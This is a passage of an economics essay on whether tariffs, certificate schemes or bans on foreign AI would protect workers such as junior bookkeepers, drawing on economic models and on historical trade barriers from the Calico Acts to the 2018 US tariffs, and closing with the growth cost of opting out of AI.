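In a simplified version, a country consumes 100 units of strategic goods. Under free trade it makes 60, exports 30 of them and imports 70. The government wants the country to make 80, so it auctions 20 extra certificates. Those and the 30 certificates from exports cover only 50 imports, so the price of a certificate rises. The higher price discourages imports and rewards exports until the country exports 40, imports 60 and makes 80.

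A trading partner can't undo the effect of certificates by secretly subsidizing its exporters, because the certificate price rises to offset the subsidy. In Kranz's model, when two countries with strong security worries set tariffs separately, the importing country still reaches its target, but at most half of the products cross the border, compared with all of them under certificates.

Kranz suggests that such schemes may become particularly relevant in a world with transformative AI. Applied to foreign AI labor, they have a clear advantage over a percentage tariff, because the tariff weakens as AI gets cheaper while a certificate's price adjusts by itself. But Kranz's targets concern secure supply, and a target for domestic production doesn't help the bookkeeper if domestic AI can meet it. If foreign AI does a reconciliation for $1 and domestic AI does it for $2, no firm would pay more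 than $1 for a certificate, because the domestic model would then be cheaper.

The scheme could be rewritten to protect jobs. Each reconciliation done by a person would create a certificate, and each one done by AI, foreign or domestic, would use one up, so people would do at least half the work. The certificate price would settle at $19.50, where a bookkeeper costs $20.50 per reconciliation after selling the certificate ($40 − $19.50) and AI costs the same after buying one ($1 + $19.50). The scheme would need no public money, and if the cost of AI fell to 50 cents, the certificate price would rise to $19.75 without a new law.

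Kranz's guarantee holds only if officials measure trade correctly, which in this version means determining whether a person or an AI did the work. A firm that passed off an AI reconciliation as a bookkeeper's would earn $19.50 instead of paying $19.50. This $39 gain equals what it would save by evading the break-even tariff.

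## Whether workers gain when foreign AI is kept out

If a government's barrier blocks the foreign AI, firms comply, no trading partner retaliates, and domestic AI is too poor to fill the gap, the accounting firm hires a junior bookkeeper again. She gains, but the firm's clients pay more for their accounts, and some of them may earn no more than she does. How workers fare as a group depends on what she would have done otherwise and how much the AI company would have charged.

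A single reconciliation costs $40 when a bookkeeper does it by hand. If foreign AI does it and she spends the time on other work, the country has both the reconciled ledger and the product of her new work, but it pays a fee abroad. The country gains if her new work is worth more than the fee. If the fee is $1, a little new work is enough. If the AI company keeps half of the saving and charges $20.50, she has to produce a little over half of what she produced before. If she finds no other work, the country loses the whole fee.

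The firm switches to AI without doing this calculation whenever the fee is below $40, so a switch that benefits the firm can leave the country poorer.

### Costs that fall on other people

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model AI as an input that a country buys from abroad at a price the supplier sets. In their model, a firm that adopts AI ignores that the fee goes abroad and that the workers it replaces push down other workers' pay when they look for new jobs.

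A firm that automates also reduces its rivals' sales. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), laid-off workers spend less, and each of N competing firms bears only 1/N of the spending lost through its own automation. If there are 20 firms and automating a task removes $10 of spending, the firm that automates loses 50 cents and its rivals lose $9.50. The paper proposes a $9.50 tax on automating the task. This argument depends on many people losing income at once, since one firm's former bookkeepers buy very little from its rivals.

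A model built in the next town lowers the bookkeeper's pay and spending just as much as one from California, so those losses are reasons to tax all AI. Only the fee gives a government a reason to put a trade barrier on foreign AI. But the fee shrinks as AI companies compete, and avoiding a $1 fee per reconciliation is a weak reason to pay $40 instead.

### When a higher price hurts workers twice

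Athey and Scott Morton's main model has two industries that sell only to local customers. Firms in one industry can switch to AI, after which they need no unskilled workers but may still need skilled ones. The unskilled workers move to the other industry, where each extra worker adds less output than the one before, so their pay falls. The industry that uses AI has lower costs, so more firms open and customers get cheaper services and more choice. If AI is cheap, the country as a whole usually gains, but the displaced workers usually lose.

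If the AI company raises its price modestly, displaced workers become cheaper in comparison, but they don't get their jobs back, because AI still costs less than they do. Firms pay the higher price, charge their customers more, and some close. A former bookkeeper who now earns less as a care assistant also faces higher prices. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm."

A higher price can help her in other circumstances:

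- It may push skilled people out of the industry that uses AI and into hers. If the two kinds of worker need each other, her pay rises.
- If both industries sell at prices set on world markets, dearer AI shifts production toward the one that employs more people like her, and her shopping costs no more. This can fail when AI is so cheap that it has replaced most of the skilled staff too. The industry that uses AI may then depend on unskilled workers more than the other one does, and they lose when it shrinks.
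- The price may rise so far that firms give up AI altogether, which is what the break-even tariff is meant to achieve.

The tariff needed to make firms hire changes with bookkeepers' pay. When every accounting firm drops its juniors, bookkeepers accept lower pay, and a reconciliation by hand might cost $30 instead of $40. The AI company can then charge at most $30, so a tariff of 2,900% is enough to make firms hire. Once they do, bookkeepers become scarce again, their pay recovers, and the tariff has to rise back toward 3,900%.

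Revenue from a tariff stays in the country, unlike the extra profit from a foreign monopolist's price increase. If the government passes the tariff revenue on to a displaced bookkeeper, she may be better off even though her old job does not return.

In the same model, a monopolist charges both for each use and for access, and if a regulator caps one fee, the monopolist raises the other. A token tax might similarly lead AI companies to collect more through subscriptions. Athey and Scott Morton prefer more competition among suppliers or limits on both fees, along with help for displaced workers to move into teaching, nursing and care work, none of which keeps AI out.

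### Local services and exporters

Levy Yeyati adds exports, which pay for the AI a country imports. His model has exporters, local services such as accounting that can use AI agents, and services such as care that only people can provide. As agents replace workers, wages fall until they reach the least that people will accept for an hour's work. While wages are above this floor, everyone who loses a job finds another, perhaps at lower pay, and cheaper agents raise the country's output. Once wages reach the floor, further displacement leaves people without paid work.

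In his proportions for Brazil, people spend about 36 out of an income of 100 on traded goods, 35 on local services and 28 on services that need people. Suppose wages are at the floor and agents take over a quarter of the tasks in local services. By his formulas, about 12% of what those firms earn then goes abroad. Exporters produce no more, because nothing in their own business has changed, so the same exports have to pay for a larger import bill. Total income falls to about 89, and paid hours fall by 14%. Carers lose about 11% of their hours, although no machine does their job, because their customers have less to spend. Exporters would have to raise their output by 12% to prevent the fall in income.

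Whether people end up able to buy less depends on the fee. The table shows the results of the same formulas at four prices for a task that costs $40 to do by hand.

| Fee per task | National income | Paid hours | Average consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | −11% | −14% | +9% |
| $5 | −11% | −14% | +1% |
| $10 | −11% | −14% | −2% |
| $20.50 | −11% | −14% | −5% |

Income and consumption can move in opposite directions because cheap agents lower the price of local services, so a smaller income can buy more of them. In this version of the model, firms spend a fixed share of their revenue on each task, so when the fee falls they buy more work for the same total bill and income doesn't change. If firms respond differently, the size of the loss changes, but extending agents to more local tasks still lowers income at the floor. Consumption is also an average, so it can rise even though people whose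 hours have fallen to zero benefit little from cheaper services.

Levy Yeyati's thresholds concern production, measured as value added at constant prices (what the country makes minus what it imports to make it). In Brazil, if AI suppliers keep more than about 15% of the saving, giving them more tasks in local services lowers production, even if the AI costs nothing to run. For exporters, the threshold is about 66%. In Mexico, the thresholds are 17% for local services and 45% for exporters.

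For the $40 task, a supplier with no running costs and a bargaining share of 0.145 charges $5.80. Above that price, the first tasks that Brazilian accounting firms hand over to agents reduce the country's output. The limit for an exporter is higher, at about $26.40, because an exporter with lower costs sells more abroad and earns the foreign currency to pay for its agents, while the accounting firms' customers are all in Brazil.

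These are scenarios in which Levy Yeyati took the proportions from 2014 accounts and assumed the share of tasks, the suppliers' costs and their bargaining share. The quarter of tasks and the fees in the table are also assumptions. He writes that his maps of gains and losses do not show "where Brazil or Mexico stand today." Other reasonable ways of sorting the accounts give a local threshold from about 0.14 to 0.30. The results also hold only if wages are at the floor. In a country close to full employment, production doesn't fall, and workers bear the cost through lower pay instead.

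Taken at face value, the model supports keeping foreign AI out of local services when suppliers are powerful and unemployment is high, while letting exporters use as much of it as they like. This is hard to turn into a rule, because the same accounting firm may keep the books of both a local clinic and a furniture exporter. Levy Yeyati points toward better terms from suppliers and more capacity to export, and doesn't derive a tariff.

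He also gives a reason to keep some bookkeepers at work even while AI is cheap. People lose bookkeeping skills without practice, and no single firm has a reason to preserve those skills for the others. Suppose that after some years without juniors, going back to manual work would cost $60 per reconciliation. An AI supplier with half the bargaining power could then raise its price from $20.50 to $30.50 when the contract is renewed. A rival supplier or a good open-weight model would prevent this at much lower cost than employing people as insurance.

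### Workers whose customers are abroad

A home barrier also offers limited protection to workers in export industries, because it doesn't bind their foreign customers. Philippine law cannot stop an American insurer from choosing an AI agent over a call center in Manila. The Philippines could forbid its own call centers to use AI, but they would then be charging $15 for work that a foreign competitor using AI sells for $3.

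Philippine outsourcing has held up so far. It employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, and it is still expanding, though entry-level jobs are the weak point (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, 2026). Contact centers have 1.68 million full-time employees, up 4% (Ayeng, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, 2026).

However, revenue is growing faster than jobs. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) describes rising export revenue alongside slowing job growth. The industry's association expects revenue of $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion by 2028, according to *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (Quiambao, 2026). That implies growth of roughly 3% to 8% a year, and if output per worker grows as fast, the industry will need no extra workers. The association's outgoing head, Jack Madrid, said the strategy had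 moved from adding staff to building skills for AI and more valuable work, according to *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (Newsbytes.PH, 2026).

India has more at stake because its technology industry employed about 5.8 million people in 2025, by its trade association's count, and sells most of its work abroad. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation has begun to replace tasks in both countries. The multinationals that cut junior hiring after adopting Copilot did not move the work to India. An Indian tariff on Copilot would not have changed that, because most of those companies were outside India.

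The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* extends the worry to poor countries in general. Almost every country that grew rich after Britain began by making textiles, and the later ones could sell cheap labor to customers who were already rich. If machines do the work for less, those customers have no reason to buy that labor, and nothing a poor country does at its own border will bring them back. The essay also suggests that cheap AI could help such countries build industries for their own people and lower the cost of good education, health care and government. A barrier against foreign AI would make both less likely.

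A barrier in a rich country affects workers in poorer countries. Suppose Germany requires that people rather than AI do all bookkeeping, but still allows imported bookkeeping. A bookkeeper in Manila at $15 may then get the work instead of a German junior at $40. If Germany also bans imported bookkeeping, the junior gets the job and the bookkeeper in Manila loses hers. Some of the gain to workers at home would therefore come from poorer workers abroad.

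### Whether AI is already too expensive

The models so far make AI companies' pricing power a reason for concern about workers. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, draw the opposite conclusion. A company with few rivals sells less AI than would be best for the economy, in order to keep the price up. That already slows the replacement of workers, at customers' expense. A tax on top would raise a price that is too high to begin with, and it would protect few workers in return. (Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.)

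For each of 525 American occupations, Lehr and Restrepo imagine an AI that can do the work at half the cost of a person, so a task that costs $40 when a person does it costs $20 to run. A monopolist would at first add a markup of about 32%, for a price of $26.40. The markup would rise to 50% in the long run, once workers had moved to other jobs and stopped competing with the AI. Lehr and Restrepo compare this with the choice of a planner who controls only the supply of AI and cares equally about welfare and avoiding disruption. The planner's markup starts at 7% for the lowest-paid jobs and under 1% for the highest-paid, and later falls to zero. In the lowest-paid jobs, the same task would at first be priced at $21.40.

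The planner does little to protect low-paid jobs, partly because not everyone in them lives in a poor household. The average American cashier lives in a household at the 42nd percentile of income, and many of the poorest households have no earnings to protect. The benefit of cheap AI also grows as people use more of it, while the harm to workers' pay is limited. The case for restraint weakens when Lehr and Restrepo cut the cost of AI further, to a fifth of the human cost.

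The argument is somewhat weaker for a country that imports its AI, because the planner counts the AI company's profits as a gain to society, and those profits would go abroad. An importer therefore has good reason to tax them, though the tax doesn't help the bookkeeper unless the government spends the revenue on her.

The argument also depends on monopoly. Lehr and Restrepo show that when AI companies compete, prices are already close to cost, and concern for workers becomes the main reason to move prices away from cost. The planner's 7% tax then makes sense for AI that does low-paid work. Bookkeeping looks closer to this case, since several companies sell capable models and others give them away. But a 7% tax would only raise the price of the $1 reconciliation to $1.07.

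### Small taxes and temporary ones

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2022) also arrive at low rates for a tax on automation. They start from the fact that an income tax treats everyone with the same income alike, so it cannot favor people in the occupations that machines are taking over. A tax on the machines helps those workers by raising their pay before tax, but it also makes production less efficient, which keeps the best rate low. Their published figures, given in MIT's *Should we tax robots?*, are 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value and 0.03% to 0.11% for imports, assuming the current American income tax.

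Robots and Chinese imports have similar estimated effects on American wages, but imports get the lower tax rate because they make up a much larger part of the economy, so taxing them does more damage for the same benefit to workers. In the paper's example, the best tax also falls as machines get cheaper, even though inequality rises. The rate on foreign AI might start closer to the rate on robots, since firms still spend little on foreign AI relative to the wages it could affect, but the same reasoning would lower the rate as spending grew.

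*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) gives a different reason why timing matters. A displaced worker will probably earn more again after retraining or changing occupation, but she can't borrow against those future earnings, so she has to cut her spending now. Firms ignore this when they automate. Slowing automation raises her income in the years when she needs it most, and Beraja and Zorzi find the slowdown worthwhile even for a government that doesn't care about inequality.

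The tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. With it, half of the automation takes place in 22 years instead of 16. Workers in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, other workers lose 0.19%, and new generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%. To give workers in the automated occupations the same gain through wage supplements, the government would have to pay them an average of about $20,000 each.

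| Source | What the tax falls on | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Costinot and Werning | Robots | 1% to 3.7% |
| Costinot and Werning | Imports | 0.03% to 0.11% |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Investment in automation | 5%, then 7%, then about zero |
| Lehr and Restrepo | AI that does the lowest-paid jobs | 7%, then zero |

All of these taxes except the one on imports, which is the smallest, apply to the technology regardless of who makes it. All are far below a break-even tariff of 3,900%. They work by delaying projects that barely pay for themselves, whereas matching invoices with AI pays for itself many times over. Some public proposals are for taxes of about the same size. Wossnig lists DuckDuckGo founder Gabriel Weinberg's proposal for a 10% surcharge on tokens, with the money held for displaced workers, and a 3% levy floated by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

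*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers begin to consider manual jobs, and suggests that this could happen soon.

The models don't match today's evidence on who is harmed. Beraja and Zorzi fitted theirs to American occupations since 1980, where automation hurt people who already had jobs and needed time to leave them. Most of the harm from AI so far has fallen on people in their early twenties whom firms never hired. They have no old occupation to leave, and in Beraja and Zorzi's results some of the losses from slowing automation fall on new generations.

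## What past protection did

Economic models can only predict how a barrier against foreign AI would affect workers, but the effects of older trade barriers are documented. Six of them, imposed over three centuries, restricted cloth, yarn, computers, websites, ships and washing machines.

| Barrier | What it restricted | Intended beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Calico Acts, Britain, 1701–1774 | Printed cotton cloth | Makers of wool and silk cloth |
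| Napoleon's blockade, 1806–1814 | British goods, including cotton yarn | The French war effort, and French industry second |
| Brazil's reserved computer market, 1977–1992 | Small computers from foreign companies | Brazilian computer makers |
| China's internet blocks, mostly since 2009 | Foreign search engines and social networks | The government, which wanted to control information |
| US Jones Act, since 1920 | Foreign ships on routes between American ports | American shipowners, shipyards and sailors |
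| US tariffs of 2018 | Washing machines, steel and many other goods | American factories and their workers |

### Cotton machines

In the late 17th century, trading companies brought Indian cottons to Europe, and English buyers liked them because they were light, brightly printed and washable. Wool and silk makers complained for decades. Parliament banned printed cottons from Asia starting in 1701, but merchants then imported plain Indian cloth and had it printed in London, so the weavers were hardly better off. After the weavers rioted, Parliament passed a second Act in 1721 that stopped people from wearing most printed cottons or furnishing their homes with them, wherever the cloth came from. Parliament had to restrict the product itself to protect the weavers because the first Act had moved part of the work to a domestic competitor, much as a ban on foreign AI would send the accounting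 firm to a domestic model.

The 1721 Act was ambiguous about blends of cotton and linen, and Parliament explicitly allowed them in 1736. Lancashire made a lot of this cloth, with linen for the lengthwise threads (the warp) and cotton for the crosswise ones. English hand spinners could make cotton thread strong enough for a warp, but not at a price anyone would pay. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny (about 1766) produced more of the weaker crosswise thread, and Richard Arkwright's frame (1769) could spin the warp too. Parliament repealed the ban on printed cottons in 1774, but it kept heavy duties on Indian cloth, and these reached 71% to 85% in 1813.

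Machine spinning therefore developed behind a trade barrier, and historians disagree about whether the barrier caused it. Some argue that a protected home market gave British firms time to learn how to copy Indian cloth. O'Brien (2019), in *The Precocious Mechanization of a Global Industry*, counts protection as a necessary condition, along with the navy, the colonies and cotton grown by enslaved people. He concedes that nobody has the data to test the competing explanations.

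In *The Calico Acts*, the blogger Pseudoerasmus (2017) doubts that banning a product is a good way to promote it. Hand spinning was cottage work, and a spinning wheel cost about a shilling, so the protected industry would not have become more efficient by growing. Pseudoerasmus also estimates that the branches of the industry that competed with Indian cloth used at most 17% of Britain's raw cotton in 1765. He considers it plausible but unproven that the Acts even delayed mechanization by decades.

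Styles's *Re-fashioning Industrial Revolution* looks instead at what people were buying. Raw cotton had become very expensive by the 1760s. Makers of cheap checked cloth used more linen, but printed cottons, muslins, velvets and ribbed stockings needed a fixed share of cotton, and demand for them was growing fast. That gave inventors a reason to make spinning cheaper. Printed cottons and muslins were substitutes for Indian goods, so the barrier may have helped somewhat. It held fairly well, since smuggled Indian prints were far less common in Britain than in France.

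The machines' effect on workers is clearer. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that around 1770 hand spinning employed about 8% of Britain's population, or 700,000 people, nearly all of them women. Machines replaced hand spinning first in cotton, then in wool and flax. In a government survey in the 1830s, 14% of the parishes that replied had no work for women, and 34% had little or irregular work. By 1851 the new factories employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. A 1780 booklet had already proposed taxing the machines because they replaced workers.

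Parliament set out to protect the wool industry from Indian cloth, and two or three generations later the women who spun its wool lost their work to English machines. Duties on Indian cloth were at their height then, but they could not help the hand spinners, whose competitors were in Lancashire.

France is a better test of what protection does, because which places got it depended on the war. When Napoleon closed the continent to British goods, traders could no longer ship yarn straight across the Channel, and smugglers had to take detours that lengthened the journey to northern France much more than to the south. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, finds that regions of the French Empire that gained more protection in this way expanded mechanized cotton spinning more. They also kept an advantage in industrial output per head until the second half of the 19th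 century, but not later. In an earlier draft, Juhász (2015) also found that mechanized spinning firms in these regions produced more per worker.

Of the six episodes, this one most resembles a barrier against foreign AI. British yarn was made by machines, so the blockade protected French hand spinners from foreign machines, as a tariff on foreign AI would protect bookkeepers. French machine spinning then grew in the protected regions. Juhász measures machines, not hand spinners' jobs, and some hand spinners may have kept their work longer where mills were slow to open. But French machines were most likely to replace them in the regions with the most protection.

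In a 2017 American Economic Association article, Juhász warned against using the study to argue for protection now. In her view, the infant-industry argument, that a young industry needs shelter until it can compete, works only for countries behind the technological frontier, and multinationals can now move technology and people abroad much faster. Most countries are behind the frontier in AI, so the argument may well apply to them. But it is an argument for building a domestic AI industry, which would also replace bookkeepers. It would do so sooner than French mills replaced spinners, because Britain banned exports of its spinning machines, while many AI developers let anyone download their models.

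### Brazil's computers

Brazil's military government began reserving the small-computer market for Brazilian companies in 1977, and a 1984 law extended the arrangement for eight years. Foreign companies such as IBM could make large computers in Brazil but not small ones. Brazilian firms took apart American computers and sold copies, first of simple machines and later of the IBM PC.

Luzio and Greenstein (1993), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, collected newspaper prices for 513 Brazilian models from 1984 to 1992. They estimated how much memory, disk space and processor type each added to the price, so that they could compare Brazilian and American computers of the same specification. Brazilian buyers paid 70% to 100% more. In 1985 they got the value for money that Americans got in mid-1981, and by 1990 they were more than five years behind. Brazilian computers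 improved quickly, at close to the American rate, but started behind and never caught up. Luzio and Greenstein put the cost to buyers at about a third of what they spent on legal computers. The published version, Luzio and Greenstein (1995), lowers this to nearly a fifth.

The policy still achieved part of its aim. Beck, in *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990*, credits it with building local technical skill and limiting the influence of multinationals for more than a decade. But much of the gain disappeared when President Collor took office in 1990 and began opening the market. Prices had been falling by about 4.6% a quarter and now fell by about 15%. Several Brazilian firms declined steeply, many engineers lost their jobs, and those who stayed ended up working in sales for joint ventures with foreign companies.

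Ossa and Redding (2026) write in *The Economics of Tariffs* that the infant-industry argument holds only if the industry eventually competes without help and its later gains outweigh both its early losses and the higher prices buyers paid in the meantime. Brazil's computer industry did not meet the first condition.

Evasion of AI barriers seems likely to follow the pattern seen in Brazil. Large companies and public offices there obeyed because officials could easily raid them. Individuals and small buyers turned to smugglers, who by one estimate supplied 65% of all PCs by 1991. These buyers had to use illegal repair shops. The accounting firm, with its twenty employees, would have been more like the smugglers' customers than like the large companies.

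Brazilian office clerks may have gained from the policy without anybody intending it, because a computer at nearly twice the price replaces fewer clerks. Luzio and Greenstein did not study clerks. Inferior AI would protect jobs in the same way. If a country's AI in December 2026 were three to five years behind the world's best, its accounting firms would be using models from late 2021 to late 2023. Those models could not reliably work through a ledger by themselves, so junior bookkeepers would still have their jobs. Of the six episodes, Brazil's is the most favorable to a shield.

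But the delay would be much harder to maintain with AI. A Brazilian firm had to copy a foreign computer part by part, using local components that cost two to five times the world price. A firm today can download a foreign open-weight model that is only months behind the best. The government would have to stop every office from using that model and stop domestic companies from building on it, which would mean deliberately holding back its own AI industry. Brazil's policy was unpopular even though it wasn't meant to hold back the domestic industry. By the end of the 1980s, exporters such as carmakers saw it as a costly obstacle because it made computer-controlled machine tools harder to get.

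### China's platforms

China is the strongest case of digital protection that ended with successful domestic firms. The government blocked Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in 2009. Google, which then had roughly a third of the Chinese search market, moved its search engine to Hong Kong in 2010 because it would no longer censor its results. China later blocked that search engine too, and Baidu took over most of the market. Tencent's messaging app WeChat, launched in 2011, now has more than a billion users. The government's main aim was to control what people could read and organize online, and the benefit to Chinese companies was a side effect.

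It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the blocks, because we can't observe China without them. Some foreign companies lost in open competition. eBay bought a Chinese auction site in the early 2000s, lost its customers to Alibaba's Taobao and closed its Chinese site in 2006. Uber sold its Chinese business to a local rival, Didi, in 2016. In South Korea, Naver stayed ahead of Google in search for many years without any such block. A huge market, local knowledge and plenty of investment might have produced strong Chinese platforms anyway, although WeChat would probably be smaller if it had to compete with WhatsApp and Facebook.

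The case closely resembles AI in one way, since China's government blocked a service that ran on foreign servers and many people got around the block with VPNs. But a messaging app becomes more useful as more of a user's friends join it, so once Chinese users had settled on WeChat, few had reason to evade the block. An accounting firm gains little from other firms using the same AI, so a domestic model would not keep its customers in the same way. China also had more than 450 million internet users in 2010, a far larger market than a country of ten million people could offer its own companies.

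The platforms created a lot of work, much of it new. More than seven million couriers earned money through the delivery company Meituan in 2023. But the platforms also destroyed old work, as foreign ones would have done. When a shopper in Chengdu buys shoes on Taobao, the local shoe shop loses the sale, just as it would have to eBay. The blocks affected which company ran the platform and where its engineers worked, but they didn't protect the shop assistant's job.

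### A century of the Jones Act

The Jones Act is the only one of the six measures that specifies which workers it protects. Since 1920 it has required ships that carry cargo between American ports to be built in the United States and to be owned and crewed mostly by Americans. Congress wanted a merchant fleet that could supply the armed forces in wartime.

The fleet of oceangoing cargo ships that meet the Act's requirements still shrank, from 193 in 2000 to fewer than 100 in the 2020s. An American yard charges about four or five times as much for a tanker or container ship as an Asian yard does, so owners order few new ships and keep old ones for a long time. Customers can also avoid the cost by sending goods by truck, rail or pipeline, which the Act doesn't cover. For decades New England bought liquefied natural gas from Trinidad because no qualifying ship could bring it from the Gulf Coast.

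Even so, the Act probably protects American sailors by raising demand for them. American ships on international routes have no such protection, and they carry less than 2% of the country's foreign trade, even with subsidies. Without the Act, foreign crews would likely do much of the coastal work too. The Act therefore comes closer to shielding existing workers than the Calico Acts or Brazil's computer policy did.

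The Jones Act protects American sailors only from foreign competition. It specifies who may crew a ship but not how many sailors the ship must carry. A cargo ship that needed forty or more people in the 1950s needs about twenty today, because automatic controls now do most of the engine room work. The remaining sailors also depend on customers who have no cheaper way to move their goods, such as people in Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

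### Washing machines and steel

In early 2018 the United States put tariffs on washing machines from nearly every country. It had already tried taxing them one country at a time. Flaaen, Hortaçsu and Tintelnot (2019), in *The Production Relocation and Price Effects of U.S. Trade Policy*, follow what the manufacturers did each time:

- In 2012 the United States put duties on certain machines made in South Korea and Mexico. The manufacturers moved production to China, which was cheaper, and American prices fell.
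- In 2016 it put duties on machines from China, which by then supplied about 80% of its imports. Production moved to Thailand and Vietnam, and prices barely changed.
- The 2018 tariffs left few places to go. Samsung and LG opened factories in the United States.

Flaaen and colleagues estimated the effect of the 2018 washing machine tariffs by comparing washing machine prices with those of other appliances. Washing machines became nearly 12% more expensive. Dryer prices rose by about as much, although no tariff applied to them, since people often buy the two together. American brands raised their prices as well. The tariffs cost consumers just over $1.5 billion a year, while the government collected about $82 million in tariffs and manufacturers reportedly added about 1,800 jobs. After subtracting the tariff revenue, consumers paid over $815,000 a year for each job. The true cost per job may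 be higher, since Samsung and LG had announced their factories in 2017, before the tariffs took effect.

A ban on one country's AI would run into the same problem as the duties of 2012 and 2016. If the accounting firm can no longer use an expensive American service, it may find that a free Chinese model matches invoices well enough, which would leave the bookkeeper worse off than before the ban.

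The cost per job does not carry over to AI as easily. The washing machine tariffs added few jobs, and they made consumers pay more for every machine, including those that American workers were already making. A barrier high enough to bring back bookkeeping by hand would cost the accounting firm's clients $46,800 a year, but nearly all of that would go to wages. Protecting labor-intensive work therefore costs much less per job.

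AI is also more like steel than like a washing machine, because firms buy it to make other things. The United States put a 25% tariff on most imported steel in March 2018. Steelmakers gained, but companies that make cars, machinery and cans, which employ many more people, had to pay more for steel. Other countries responded with tariffs on American exports. Ossa and Redding report that Flaaen and Pierce studied the 2018–2019 tariffs as a whole and found that employment fell in the most exposed manufacturing industries relative to the rest. Higher input costs and foreign retaliation outweighed the protection. The study compares industries with one another, so it does not give a total number of jobs lost.

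A tariff that brought bookkeepers back would raise the furniture maker's costs in the same way. The larger the share of a firm's costs that AI could have cut, the more its position resembles that of a company that buys steel.

The 2018 US tariffs also give a government little reason to expect foreign sellers to absorb its tax. Ossa and Redding review a range of studies and find that foreign exporters hardly lowered their prices, so American importers, shops and consumers paid nearly all of the tariffs. They call this puzzling, since the United States is a large enough buyer to push prices down. AI companies with high profit margins have more room than steelmakers to cut their prices, but a country much smaller than the United States would be unwise to count on them doing so.

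### Cases that would count against this reading

Across the six episodes, protection often built up a domestic industry or kept one alive, but it did much less to preserve the old way of working. In cotton, protection coincided with faster mechanization, and in France it probably caused it. But these six episodes are well known, and historians give less attention to barriers that kept a few thousand people in their old jobs than to those that ended in a great industry or an expensive failure. Ossa and Redding's review of industrial policy also reports mixed results. They cite evidence that it developed the targeted industries in South Korea and in Chinese shipbuilding, but they find less success in Latin America. They also note that there is less evidence on whether such policies made the countries as a whole better off.

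The strongest evidence that trade barriers alone can preserve jobs would be a country that kept out foreign goods, let its own firms mechanize, and still had large numbers of people working by hand decades later. Japan's rice farms are not such a case, because the farms survived much better than the jobs. Japan blocked almost all rice imports until the 1990s and has kept very high tariffs since. But the number of people who mainly work in farming fell from nearly 12 million in 1960 to little more than 1 million, as tractors and planting machines took over and young people left for the cities.

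Old jobs have lasted longer where laws restricted the machines that could replace them. Since 1985 India has reserved certain kinds of cloth, including some saris, for handlooms. About 3.5 million people still worked in handweaving and related jobs at the 2019–20 census, down from about 6.5 million in the mid-1990s. Many earn very little, and factories copy their designs illegally. New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own tanks since 1949, and attendants there still do it for them. Both laws apply to domestic and foreign businesses alike, so they resemble the Illinois rule on therapy more than a tariff.

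An import barrier alone could preserve old jobs if domestic firms could not get the new technology at all, as in Tokugawa Japan, which shut out most foreign technology along with foreign trade. Russia may come closest to testing this for AI, because American AI companies do not serve it and its own models are weaker than China's. If junior programmers and office workers there have kept their jobs better than those in, say, Poland, that would be evidence that lack of access protects jobs. The comparison would be difficult, because the war has taken hundreds of thousands of young men out of the Russian labor market and left employers short of workers.

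## What opting out would cost in growth

The surest way to bring back the bookkeeper's job is to require that a person do the work, whether the AI that could replace them is foreign or domestic. A country that extended this rule to software, design, translation, customer service and most other office work would have opted out of advanced AI. Many of its junior jobs would survive, at least for a while, but its people would be poorer than they could have been. How much poorer depends on how much other countries gain from AI, and forecasts of that gain differ by a factor of twenty.

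### Where the income goes

Opting out first makes services more expensive. Most of the extra $39 that the accounting firm's clients pay for a reconciliation goes to the bookkeeper as wages, so the country's loss is the other work she might have done. A country that keeps hundreds of thousands of people matching invoices will be short of workers for jobs that machines can't do, such as caring for the elderly.

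Exports weaken next, because the furniture maker pays $40 for work that costs its foreign rivals $1. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht compares this to high energy prices, which have already made industries in many countries uncompetitive. The government could let exporters use AI, but then their clerks would lose their jobs, and every firm would try to pass as an exporter. It could instead keep out foreign furniture, but then hotels and offices would pay more for chairs and need protection themselves. Leicht expects the barriers to spread through the economy this way.

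Slower research probably matters less in the first few years. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the Anthropic Institute (part of the company that makes Claude), Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) estimate that faster discovery raises American output per worker by well under 1% by 2030, even if AI advances extremely fast, because research still has to wait for experiments and other physical work. They think the true effect is likely to be larger, since their model leaves out some of the ways automation and research speed each other up. A medium-sized country also gets most of its new ideas from abroad. Research is the easiest thing to exempt from the barriers, since it makes up only about 3.5% of American GDP and an exemption would put few jobs at risk.

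Firms and skilled people can move to countries that allow foreign AI. A software company whose staff must write all their code by hand will struggle to compete with one that uses AI agents, and its founders can start again abroad with little more than laptops. Programmers and researchers are well paid, so each one who leaves costs the treasury more in lost tax than the average taxpayer would. Kranz warns that relocation could become a bigger problem if AI and robots take over much of the work, because production that needs fewer people might move more easily to countries with looser rules.

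### How the loss compounds

Suppose two countries each have an income of 100. The one that has opted out grows by 2% a year and the other by 5%.

100 × 1.02²⁰ = 149

100 × 1.05²⁰ = 265

After twenty years, the first country has 149 / 265, or about 56%, of the income it would have had. Its income is still about 50% higher than when it started. In the first year the gap is only 3%, which few people would notice.

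The result depends heavily on the growth rate elsewhere:

| Growth elsewhere | Income after 10 years, as a share of what it would have been | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 95% | 91% |
| 3% | 91% | 82% |
| 5% | 75% | 56% |
| 10% | 47% | 22% |

The 2% figure is a guess. Weak exports and emigration would lower it, but cheaper imports and new foreign ideas would raise it, since a country that bans AI at home can still buy a drug that AI helped discover.

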